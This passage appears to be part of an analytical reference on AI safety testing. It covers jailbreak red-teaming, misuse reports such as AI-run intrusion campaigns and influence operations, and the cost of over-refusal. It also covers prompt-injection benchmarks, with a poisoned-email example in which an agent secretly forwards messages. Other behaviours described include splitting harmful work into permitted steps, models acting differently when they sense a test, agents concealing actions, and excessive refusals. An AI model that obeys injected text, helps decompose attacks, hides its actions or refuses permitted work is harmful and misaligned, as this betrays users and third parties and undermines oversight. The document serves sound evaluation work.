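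The jump from 5.8% to 97.3% exaggerates the progress, because the attackers had practised on models like GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI makes the same point about the low scores. It doesn't state how many prompts are in the set, but the margins of error are consistent with about 350 to 400 independent prompts per row. That many prompts is enough to measure a large difference but far too few to find a rare failure.

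Severe biology attacks succeeded 27% of the time against Luna and 1.8% of the time against Astra, the other new model. An attacker who can switch models and doesn't need the most capable one might therefore start with Luna. The attacker would still have to get past the classifiers, so the gap between the finished products is probably smaller.

A jailbreak that works only for fraud, stalking or harassment cannot lower any score in this table. OpenAI tests some of these harms elsewhere, for example by checking whether Astra refuses to commit fraud when it works as an agent. But it bases those tests on difficult requests from real use, which are usually weaker attacks than requests that a program has refined against the model.

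### Simulated people

OpenAI tests Astra on mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance with simulated users that hold long conversations and react to its replies. It scores every reply, so a dangerous answer counts even if the conversation ends well. This method is much better than a list of single questions, but it still depends on what its designers know about people in distress, and it can't show where a real person would have read a reply differently.

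Anthropic tested how well Mythos 5.1 could plan and run a covert influence campaign, using a "helpful-only" version of the model that has no safeguards. The score fell in the range that Anthropic associates with the second tier of its scale for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared to have reached its ceiling and the targets were simulated. That reasoning is fair, but it leaves a worrying score unresolved because the test was too weak to support a conclusion.

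The biology trials of Mythos 5.2 show what a more expensive test can add. Each of the two scenarios had 16 participants. Thirteen in one scenario and 14 in the other said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with Claude Opus 5.5, a slightly earlier Anthropic model. The trials also exposed persistent failures in the model's judgment, such as exaggerating how new a minor variation was. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model stayed below its next biology threshold, but complains that nobody outside the company knows what result would have crossed it.

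Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 contains a small hint that models improve more in the areas that get more of a company's attention. In long conversations, Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on tracking and surveillance and on influence operations, two harms that mainly affect people other than the customer. One release is thin evidence, however, and Anthropic doesn't link the scores to how much work it put into each subject.

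More simulation may also bring diminishing returns, because models increasingly notice when someone is testing them. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 used tools that read the model's internal activity. In 43% of transcripts, these tools suggested that the model had treated the situation as a test and let that influence a real choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Until someone measures that, the number of simulated conversations is a weak guide to how the model treats real people.

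### Tests built from real conversations

OpenAI builds its main test of difficult requests, the Production Benchmarks, to resemble hard conversations from real use, with an emphasis on cases that its existing models handled badly. It draws on similar material to test agents, cybersecurity and the treatment of teenagers. It measures factual errors using ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a mistake.

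This makes sense because OpenAI's older tests had become too easy and real users come up with things no tester would think of. The company also found that practice environments based on real cyber conversations were much more realistic than the ones it had made up.

The drawback is that a company's traffic comes from people who already use its products. Someone who tried a chatbot in a poorly supported language and gave up leaves very little data. Users can also report only the mistakes they notice, so a lawyer might report an invented court case that a client would believe. The victim of a scam won't appear as a user. The scammer's requests may be in the logs, but someone has to know what to look for to find them.

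A random review can also miss failures in small groups by chance. Suppose a company reviews 10,000 random conversations. One group of users accounts for half of them, and 1% of its conversations go wrong, so the review finds about 50 failures. Another group accounts for one conversation in a thousand, and 5% of its conversations go wrong. The review will find an average of 0.5 failures in this group, with a 61% chance of finding none, even though the group's failure rate is five times that of the first.

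OpenAI deliberately picks difficult cases, which helps if its staff know which groups to look for. If they don't, the bias toward current users can reinforce itself. The company fixes the problems those users run into, the product then suits them better, and they supply the material for the next test.

Invented test cases can fill some of the gaps. When OpenAI tested the system that monitors Astra for misuse, it added some to cover behaviour it wanted to catch but hadn't seen in production. It would have needed something like them anyway for Astra's new hacking abilities, since no earlier customer could have used them.

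Privacy may also create a gap in testing. OpenAI has promised not to retain some customers' data, and it presumably can't turn conversations it doesn't keep into test cases. The products those customers build may therefore have little influence on the tests, however many people use them.

The 54,000 simulated coding tasks have a similar bias, because they came from OpenAI's own employees. On a matched set of these tasks, Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than its predecessor. OpenAI treats this mainly as evidence about risks inside the company, since its employees and customers use the coding agent differently.

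A result from the company's own app may not carry over to the API either. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, its consumer site, than through the API. The site's standing instructions include safety guidance that products built on the API may lack.

### Paying customers and unnecessary refusals

Real conversations are especially good at revealing unnecessary refusals. These refusals directly hurt the developer's business, because the person who gets a useless answer is often a paying customer. Both companies measure them closely.

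Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1 and accepted that its classifiers would block some harmless work. Ten weeks later it launched Fable 5.2, which blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Anthropic says the new safeguards are as strong as the old ones. This could well be true, since a more accurate classifier can block fewer harmless requests and still catch as many harmful ones. But it is also the claim a company with frustrated customers would most like to make, so it should get at least as much outside testing as the drop in refusals.

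Commercial pressure doesn't always outweigh safety. OpenAI's new model, Astra, was safer than GPT-5.6 Sol but more frustrating to use, at least on SecureBio's test of its biology safeguards. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%.

### What counts as finding nothing

Both companies report that a group of testers found no serious jailbreak, but they define "serious" differently. Anthropic said a bug bounty for Fable 5 had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, ITPro reported in June. For Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. OpenAI judges a jailbreak first by how much forbidden help it unlocks and then by how much it damages the model's abilities, and the four firms found nothing that met its criteria.

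These are sensible ways to rank findings, because a trick that works once or leaves the model confused is less dangerous than a reliable one. But they also mean that a company can truthfully report no jailbreaks in a category while testers are still finding lesser ones. Testers found no universal jailbreaks in Fable 5, but within weeks a technique emerged that was serious enough to prompt export controls. The category matters because a jailbreak that works on cybersecurity can cause trouble even if it doesn't work on every forbidden subject.

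### Hours, prompts and pages

The amount of work done in an hour of testing varies widely. Astra, which could use up to 64 AI assistants at once, spent 29 hours breaking into a test version of a web browser and 12 more adapting the attack to the official release. Those hours are hardly comparable to hours a person spends typing into a chat window, and people also differ greatly in skill.

The access testers get can matter more than the time they have. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, delivered preliminary findings four days later and finished on November 13, four days before the public release. Some of the versions it tested had the outer classifiers switched off. An early version of this kind rarely refused requests in SecureBio's test about evading biosecurity screening, although earlier models had refused in the same conditions. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that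 refused every request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so a team that tested only those could have worked for months without noticing that the model rarely refused when the classifiers were off.

The 200,000 GPU-hours are equally hard to interpret. OpenAI measured them in equivalent hours on an A100, an older Nvidia chip. A thousand A100s would take just over eight days to do that much computing. The figure includes the computing Astra used to answer but not what the programs attacking it used, and OpenAI describes it as a partial accounting. The number could also fall while the testing improves, because more efficient attackers need fewer attempts.

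Prompt counts can also mislead, because a thousand prompts may be a thousand ideas or small variations on one. They don't account for the size of each task either. Irregular's 258 challenges include 226 that involve finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, but only ten that test long operations, so an average score across the whole set would barely reflect the results on those ten.

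Page counts may be the worst measure of where testing went. In the Fable 5.1 card, the sections on the robustness of the cyber safeguards and on mental health each take up about four pages. The cyber chapter has 14 pages and the chapter on the model's own welfare has 27, but this doesn't show that Anthropic cares twice as much about welfare. In OpenAI's Astra card, the main section on jailbreaks is about two pages long, and the 200,000 GPU-hours are covered in a single paragraph much later. Some material may be included mainly for protection, and Mowshowitz remarks that many things "need to be in the system card in case something goes wrong".

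### What the companies leave out

The summaries at the front of the Anthropic and Astra cards don't give a total testing budget, the number of testers, or a breakdown of hours by language or user group. Without a total, an outsider can't tell whether the 200,000 GPU-hours were most or a small part of OpenAI's automated attacks. OpenAI's account of the four private firms also leaves out how long they worked and which languages they used. The most useful addition would be a list of the surfaces each company decided not to test, with its reasons.

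Some secrecy makes sense. OpenAI's chapter on safeguards summarises a longer internal report and leaves out details that could help attackers. The company also kept its three detailed biological scenarios private, but showed them to selected outsiders for comment. A table of testing hours by language could also help attackers, since a zero would reveal an untested language. The companies could still show that table to outside evaluators, and it's hard to see how knowing the total budget would help an attacker.

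Comparisons over time are also difficult. OpenAI warns that readers generally shouldn't compare new scores with those in older cards, because its policies, graders and test data keep changing. It also retires tests that have become too easy, which is reasonable but ends the record of scores on those tests. On September 22, nearly three weeks after the Astra launch, OpenAI corrected the model's published health scores because it had set up the original test wrongly.

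## Biological and cyber misuse compared with reported attacks

Much of the hardest adversarial testing focuses on biology and cyberattacks, but most of the misuse that companies report falls outside these two areas. This focus may still be reasonable, because the most common attacks aren't always the most dangerous.

### OpenAI's threat models

In the Astra card, OpenAI describes two kinds of biological attacker: a novice trying to make a known pathogen and an expert trying to make a new one. They correspond to two levels in the company's Preparedness Framework. A model is "High" if it gives novices meaningful help with known threats. It is "Critical" if it helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering process without people. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology but not Critical.

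OpenAI expects a novice to need repeated, tailored help with laboratory work. It is therefore less concerned about one harmful answer getting past its safeguards than about a user who keeps asking, and it uses refusals, blocks and bans to make persistence difficult. Its plans for experts are less advanced. It is writing four detailed scenarios, and it held a two-day workshop where 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists discussed the obstacles an expert would face, from coming up with an original idea to automating the laboratory.

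For cyberattacks, OpenAI has three catastrophic scenarios:

- Someone develops an exploit that can spread by itself through a widely used system.
- Someone disrupts industrial control systems or other critical infrastructure.
- Someone breaks into international financial systems and causes billions of dollars in losses.

In each scenario, OpenAI asks whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, money or effort the attack requires, for both well-resourced and smaller groups. It also considers attacks with no malicious user, in which Astra itself breaks into something without permission.

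OpenAI recognises that a user can assemble a harmful project from steps that its rules allow individually, and can spread those steps over several sessions, accounts and products. A reviewer who sees one request at a time may find nothing wrong, so OpenAI says it assesses risk across a whole operation or campaign. That is the right level for assessing risk, but it makes testing much more expensive, because a red team has to imitate a project that might last for weeks.

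### Counting the reported cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It contains 44 cases, counting each of the seven AI developers that Anthropic accuses of copying its models as a separate case.

OpenAI's disclosures from June to October 2026 add at least six cases. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* describes two groups of accounts that probably came from China. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* describes a fake think tank, and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covers one Russian and one Iranian operation. The sixth case is a scam operation in Poipet, Cambodia, that used ChatGPT for romance fraud, fake investments and bogus police scams, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking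 ChatGPT*.

In May, Google reported the first case in which it believed an attacker had used AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown software flaw. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google found it first and thinks that may have prevented its wide use.

| Main harm | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Usual access | Products, where stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 6 | 0 | 1 | Own accounts; stolen API keys in three cases | API, coding agent |
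| Covert influence | 9 | 5 | 0 | Own accounts | ChatGPT, Claude's API and coding agent |
| Surveillance | 10 | 0 | 0 | Own accounts | Claude's chat app and coding agent |
| Conventional weapons | 6 | 0 | 0 | Own accounts, some with a disguised location | Claude's chat app and coding agent |
| Worrying biological research | 5 | 0 | 0 | Resellers and accounts with a disguised location | Mostly unstated |
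| Fraud | 1 | 1 | 0 | Resellers; own accounts | Claude's API, ChatGPT |
| Copying a model | 7 | 0 | No count | Resellers and fake accounts | API |

*Reported cases by main harm, although several fit more than one row*

Two of Anthropic's six intrusion cases also involved extortion. None of the 51 cases relied entirely on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, but an AI company would have little chance of seeing such a case. Some operations combined Claude with models that the attackers ran themselves. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished platform ran on local models, so when Anthropic banned the account, the consultant lost Claude's engineering help but the surveillance was not stopped.

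These figures are a poor guide to how often each kind of misuse happens, because Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases. In a separate study, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About 560 of them had used AI to write malware or other offensive tools, based on a percentage in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Fraud is probably undercounted too. An August 2025 report from Anthropic covered a romance-scam bot, a shop for stolen payment cards and a supplier of false identities, and such businesses are unlikely to have nearly disappeared within a year.

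### Two intrusions run largely by AI

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign that it had noticed in mid-September and attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. The attackers had built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and used it to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They broke into a few of them.

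Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, which included looking for weaknesses, collecting passwords and sorting through stolen data. People chose the targets and stepped in at a few important decisions. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results.

By September 2026, Anthropic reported that every type of attacker it had investigated worked this way. Anyone can download software that provides much of the same functionality.

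One of those attackers was a French-speaking activist who, in the spring of 2026, targeted European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and the software companies that served them. The activist searched public software packages for API keys that Anthropic's customers had accidentally exposed, and used those keys to run the campaign for a month. The traffic blended in with that of the keys' owners. AI agents explored the targets, reviewed code and checked findings from other models.

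The activist tracked 42 organisations and broke into at least 14. From one platform for managing political campaigns, the activist took about 140,000 records, some of which included people's political opinions. Data taken from other victims included donor and membership records, a mailbox with 15,000 messages, and student applications with data about minors. The activist combined this material with tens of millions of rows from older data breaches and published a search service on the dark web, where anyone could search by name for people connected with the targeted political movement. Anthropic says that one person built the whole service.

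Most of the harm fell on people who had no relationship with Anthropic. The customers who had exposed their keys were also victims. Anthropic's checks on new accounts would have done little to stop someone using those customers' keys, and a red team that attacks only the model would miss this route.

### Where testing and reported misuse differ

The companies test cyber capability heavily, and attackers use it, but the tests and the attacks involve different skills. OpenAI's most serious scenarios require new exploits against well-protected targets. Anthropic found that attackers mostly relied on stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched equipment. They mainly used Claude to save labour, which let one person attack dozens of organisations at once. A model could therefore do badly on the hardest exploit tests and still be very useful to a criminal with modest skills.

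That gap is narrowing. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates, that used Claude to search security and network products for unknown flaws. One automated process found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. This case and Google's make OpenAI's interest in new exploits look well founded.

The evidence fits particularly well with the idea that people can cause harm by combining steps that are each permitted. A group in northern Yemen divided its work on missile-guidance software among many sessions and test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success. A Russian procurement manager trying to get around European trade controls asked for price quotes, supplier lists and tender documents, each of which looked mundane on its own. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian developer of surveillance malware, but was less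 consistent once the developer had broken the work into smaller tasks.

Covert influence and surveillance account for 24 of the 51 cases, but OpenAI's fixed jailbreak test covers neither. Anthropic's safeguards also failed in fairly ordinary ways in these two areas. In one Chinese case, Claude refused to help with a report on suppressing dissent, but later produced guidance that named ten private citizens for the authorities to "control". In another, it complied over many sessions. Anthropic says it is using these failures to train its models and develop new safeguards.

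More testing of the model might not have caught the largest fraud in Anthropic's report. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised that all the profiles were human, though Claude ran about three in four of them. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 of these fake profiles chatted with at least 25,000 people, who had to pay to continue after using up a quota. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, so no single conversation revealed the deception. Some users mentioned serious illness or distress, and Claude usually stayed in character. A tester would have to examine the business as well as the chatbot to find this kind of failure.

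Copying is the only harm in the table where the AI company is an obvious victim. Anthropic says operators linked to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, collected over 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to train their own models. Google (2026) says private companies frequently try to extract its models too. Anthropic has responded with specialised classifiers, identity checks and changes that make Claude's reasoning harder to collect. It argues, reasonably, that a copied model is also a public danger because the safeguards aren't copied with it. But it would have a strong commercial motive to stop the copying even if nobody else were at risk.

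Reported misuse sometimes changes what companies test. Alongside its report, Anthropic introduced evaluations of conventional weapons development and of locating people from fragments of information. It had also recently launched classifiers to detect work on weapons and powerful explosives.

### Whether biological testing is excessive

Only five of the 51 cases concern biology, and none describes an attack. Anthropic says it isn't accusing the scientists involved of intending harm. This doesn't necessarily mean that companies should move their biological testers to fraud or surveillance, where there are many real victims.

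The low count is weak evidence, partly because companies have only just begun to publish such cases. Anthropic believes that before its September report, no private company had publicly shared evidence of possible misuse of its platform for biological weapons development.

The count also depends on what a company is looking for. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, spread more easily and evade the immune system. It was planned for a military institute. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform hid its users' location and used a service that retains no conversations. Anthropic might never have investigated if it hadn't already had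 a biology classifier.

Anthropic's regional restrictions probably skew the sample as well. Two researchers were using Claude to redesign toxins, and Anthropic banned them for using it from unsupported countries. Its biology classifier had let most of their work through, as intended, because it is designed to keep novices away from known weapons. A scientist doing the same work in a permitted country could have gone unnoticed.

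Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) partly addresses these blind spots by drawing on work for organisations that have been attacked, as well as on activity in Gemini, Google's own model. That work gives Google some chance of seeing attacks made with other companies' models. Because it depends on victims asking for help, it works much better for intrusions than for biology, where a laboratory preparing a weapon would not report itself.

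Safeguards also reduce the number of serious cases that investigators can find, which can make the danger look exaggerated. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting bird flu to mammals, but used only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models, because classifiers blocked such work on the stronger ones. Anthropic thinks the help was mostly clerical. The case might have been much more alarming if the researcher had used a stronger model.

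Determined users may switch to less restrictive models. The chikungunya platform began using more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse. Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, tried to copy Fable's cyber skills, but gave up and turned to the older Opus 4.6 and a rival company's model because it thought their safeguards were weaker. Both cases resemble the weakest-link behaviour in Varian's model, except that the weakest link may belong to another company.

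The main reason to keep testing for biological misuse is that a rare event can account for most of the expected harm. Suppose criminals use a model for 1,000 frauds a year that cost $50,000 each, or $50 million in total. Suppose the same model adds a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an engineered pandemic that would cost $10 trillion. The pandemic's expected annual cost is $1 billion, 20 times that of the frauds. Yet over ten years, investigators would count 10,000 frauds and, with 99.9% probability, no such pandemic.

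Ten years without a pandemic would be very weak evidence about the true risk. Even if the chance of a pandemic were 25% a year, the probability of a decade without one would be about 6%.

This argument's weakness is that it depends on a probability nobody can measure. If the chance of the pandemic is 1 in 200,000 a year, its expected cost equals that of the frauds. If the chance is 1 in a million, the frauds' expected cost is five times the pandemic's. Anyone who wants a larger biology budget can choose a high probability, so the estimate has to come from evidence about how much the model adds to a real attacker's abilities.

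Much larger expected harm doesn't justify proportionally more testing. In the allocation model from the start of this reference, with k = 0.02 and everyone's losses counted, biology should get about 150 more hours than fraud (ln 20 / 0.02). A team with 400 hours would spend 275 on biology and 125 on fraud.

A company looking only at its own losses would worry much less about the pandemic, because it can't lose more than it is worth. If it is worth $500 billion, its expected loss from the pandemic is at most $50 million a year, compared with $1 billion for society as a whole. Ordinary liability therefore gives a company too little reason to test for the worst disasters, even if courts are willing to make it pay for all the damage.

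The reported cases support a narrower criticism, that biological testing may concentrate on the wrong people. OpenAI's current safeguards and Anthropic's classifier are designed mainly around novices and known threats. All five of Anthropic's cases involve working scientists, several with state support, whose research could lead to either treatments or weapons. Testing how well a classifier recognises a famous pathogen doesn't show whether these scientists should get help. Anthropic concludes that providers need to check who their users are and what institutions they belong to, and should offer the most advanced biological capabilities only to people they trust.

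### How safeguards vary between harms and developers

The AI Security Institute has tested safeguards from several developers, so it can make comparisons that a single company can't. Its contribution to the September 2026 Astra card instead covered how easily people can monitor the model's reasoning. OpenAI reports that the institute found up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing in long simulated cyberattacks. If that also happened in the public product, outside investigators would find it harder to work out what an attacker had done.

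In December 2025, the institute reported that its testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had examined, but that the effort required varied greatly. Finding one for biological misuse took about 10 minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. The institute also found that protection depended heavily on the developer and the kind of harmful request.

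These times were measured a year ago, and automated attackers have improved since. The times are also for specialists, and a novice's may be very different. Still, a fortyfold difference suggests that a company can make misuse much harder when it puts enough work into the problem. Weak protection against other harms may therefore reflect a choice about where to put that work.

### The cost of blocking too much

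Unnecessary refusals were a particular problem in biology because Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. The system passed them to a less capable model, as it did with flagged cybersecurity requests. Anthropic calls this switch a fallback. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced that an update had cut these fallbacks by about 85% in tests across the company's products. People could then use Fable much more freely to interpret lab results, understand symptoms or study biology.

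The original restrictions had a commercial benefit as well as a cost. Anthropic says a precise classifier would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. Using a crude one let it start selling Fable for other uses sooner. It then rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. The 85% figure measures the drop in fallbacks, but not how many of those fallbacks had been mistakes or whether the new version misses dangerous requests more often. Anthropic says only that it checked that the classifier still "generally" responds to harmful and dual-use research.

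Even an excellent classifier will annoy many people when dangerous requests are rare. If users ask a million biology questions, ten of them dangerous, a classifier that catches all ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will block about 10,000 harmless questions. Most of these mistakes do the user little harm.

The restrictions affect professionals more. After the August update, Fable still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, so researchers couldn't yet use it for professional biology or drug development, as Anthropic acknowledged. In cybersecurity, defenders use working demonstrations of flaws to decide what to fix first. The ordinary version of Astra completed only 2.4% of OpenAI's tasks requiring such a demonstration, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue, a form of access for vetted defenders.

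OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its protections. Before the launch, it warned that its checks would initially cause more friction than it ultimately wanted, and might interrupt long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Vetting can reduce these problems for established organisations, but an independent researcher may find it harder to prove that a dangerous-looking request is legitimate.

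## Prompt injection against AI agents

In a prompt injection attack, a stranger harms the AI company's customer, whereas most of the misuse described so far was by customers against other people. If the product leaks the customer's files, the customer can cancel the subscription. The company's share of this harm is therefore high in the allocation model, so even a company that cares only about revenue should test for prompt injection nearly as hard as an outsider would want.

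The two motives don't match perfectly. A successful attack on an agent that reads email exposes not only the inbox's owner but also the people who wrote to them, who never chose to use an AI agent. The strong commercial motive still probably helps explain why the public record is unusually good. That record includes results for separate surfaces, contests with cash prizes, and scores for rival models on the same benchmark.

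### A poisoned email

Anthropic gives an example. An attacker sends the user an email and, in hidden text, asks for the last month of internal messages to be forwarded to an outside address. The user, who may never open the email, asks an agent to summarise the inbox. The agent has to read the email to do this. If it treats the hidden text as an instruction, it forwards the messages as though the user had requested it. It may then write a good summary that doesn't mention what it sent.

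Any agent that can both read private data and act for its user is exposed to prompt injection. An attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim. Even if it works only 1% of the time, it hijacks about ten agents.

Developers train models to ignore injected instructions and also add defences around the model. Anthropic uses probes that inspect material before the agent acts on it. A setting called auto mode adds a classifier that can block a dangerous action, so an attack has to get past both the probes and the classifier.

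### The Gray Swan competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week public competition run by Gray Swan. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. Britain's AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored it. Anthropic proposed the competition and advised on its design, and Meta helped develop the scenarios.

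In 18 of the 41 scenarios, the agent used tools such as email, shopping or smart-home software. In 15 it worked on code, and in the other eight it operated a computer through screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard ("computer use"). Each scenario specified the user's task, where the attacker could insert text, and the harmful action the attacker wanted. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took that action and hid it from the user.

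About 3% of attempts succeeded, with rates from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded most often in tool use (4.8%), followed by computer use (3.1%) and coding (2.5%). The coding scenarios drew on real coding sessions, which Dziemian and colleagues suspect made them more like the models' safety training. If so, the ranking of the three partly reflects how the organisers built the scenarios.

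Anthropic's models did best in a contest that Anthropic itself proposed, which is a little awkward. However, the organisers hid the models' names from participants, and most models faced 130 to 160 different attackers, so Claude probably didn't do best just because it was tested less rigorously. Gray Swan also works for several of the companies whose models it ranks, which gives it a milder version of the conflict of interest Anderson saw in certification laboratories.

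The rules favoured attackers in some ways. Attackers could see the conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action to aim for, and Gray Swan asked companies to turn off any extra filters. But attackers couldn't adapt to the agent's replies over several turns. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, rather than an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

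The competition also showed which attacks carry over between models. The 44 selected attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, while the selected attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that worked across 21 scenarios and nine models. These made up a small share of the 8,648 successes, but they are worrying because a criminal who can't see the victim's conversation needs a general attack.

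### What success after 15 attempts means

Gray Swan turns successful attacks from its competitions into a benchmark for newer models. For the version in Anthropic's September card, it removed duplicates and kept 1,804 attacks that worked well across models, covering 37 scenarios. It then estimated the probability that at least one of k attempts would succeed in each scenario and averaged the results.

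That probability rises with k, but more slowly than it would if attempts were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from an older Gray Swan benchmark, on which attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the last two figures would be about 38% and 99%. The gap probably exists because some scenarios are easy to attack and almost no attack works on others, so an attacker who can choose the target will do better than the average.

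On the new benchmark, Fable 5.1's rate was 0.1% after one attempt, 0.7% after ten and 1.0% after 15. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 8.5% after 15 attempts, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In Anthropic's comparison, which predates Astra, the best model from another company was Gemini 3.7 Flash at 9.2%, and most of the others fell between 24% and 53%.

The 1.0% is based on only five successful attacks, which Anthropic reports from 7,124 runs. Chance could plausibly produce that count if the true rate were half or twice as high. That uncertainty is too small to explain the difference from Astra, but it makes comparisons between closer rates risky.

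### Why 1.0% and 8.5% aren't strictly comparable

Both companies used attacks from Gray Swan's competitions in the first half of 2026. Astra faced 1,810 attacks and Fable 5.1 faced 1,804, a difference that would matter little if everything else were equal.

The safeguards probably matter more. Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1 without its probes for prompt injection but with its usual blocking classifiers. OpenAI describes a "safeguards-enabled checkpoint" for Astra, but an outsider can't tell from that description whether the protection was equivalent. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested other companies' models through those companies' public services, which may include extra safeguards.

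Fable 5.1's score also partly reflects its fallback, Opus 4.8, which handled 23% of runs. The fallback made almost no difference on this benchmark, where success rates were 0.06% for Opus 4.8 and 0.07% for Fable 5.1.

A model tends to do worse on attacks designed specifically for it. Anthropic reports scores only for models that weren't targets in the competitions, which removes the most obvious unfairness, but attacks written for one company's older models could still work especially well on its newer ones. Fable 5.1 was probably more robust than Astra on these attacks, but the results don't establish that it is exactly eight and a half times safer.

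### The weakest surface depends on the attacker

The fixed benchmark suggests that Fable 5.1's main weakness is computer use, but other tests in the same card suggest it is coding. For several of these other tests, Gray Swan used Shade, a program that learns to improve its attacks. Gray Swan trained Shade on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts per scenario against the new models.

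| Surface | Fixed attacks, at least one success in 15 | Other tests, share of attempts that succeeded | Same tests with injection safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 0.0% | None reported | None reported |
| Computer use | 4.1% | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Coding, older Shade | 0.3% | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger Shade | 0.3% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Browser | Not included | 2.64% | 0% |

*Results for Claude Fable 5.1. The two coding rows share one fixed-attack result.*

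In the coding tests, even the model with extra safeguards failed at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios against the stronger version of Shade. But in the test without those safeguards, every successful attack went through Opus 4.8, the fallback model. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

Fable 5.1 may not be immune to prompt injection in coding, because Shade had learned on earlier Claude models and its attacks probably suited Opus 4.8 better. But customers also get the fallback model's answers, so a safeguard meant to stop them from harming others with cyberattacks was exposing them to a model that was easier to hijack. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

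Sonnet 5, a less capable Claude model that didn't use the fallback, did better in these coding tests, so customers can't assume that the most capable Claude model is always the safest. When Sonnet 5 could reason before answering, 0.3% of attacks from the older version of Shade succeeded against it, compared with 19.47% from the stronger version. Anthropic had already reported that Sonnet 5 resisted prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6.

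Anthropic tests browser use separately, with 110 environments and ten attempts in each. Attackers developed the injections against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then used them on newer models. Without its injection safeguards, Fable 5.1 failed in ten environments. With auto mode on, it didn't fail in any of the 1,100 attempts. That result is encouraging, but it is still consistent with a true failure rate of nearly 0.3%, and the attackers hadn't developed their injections against auto mode.

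### OpenAI's 99.79%

OpenAI's internal result for Astra looks far better than Gray Swan's. Astra resisted indirect attacks, which arrive through outside material, in 99.79% of queries, up from 96.23%. It scored 99.99% when users directly tried to override a developer's instructions. Direct attacks seem easier to resist. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) found the same pattern in the previous model, which handled direct attacks well but did worse against attacks that came through tools and outside content.

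Repeated attempts explain part of the difference from Gray Swan's 8.5%. A defence rate of 99.79% means that 0.21% of attacks succeed. At that rate, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 3.1% of the time. The remaining gap must come from differences in the attacks, the scenarios, the safeguards and how failures cluster.

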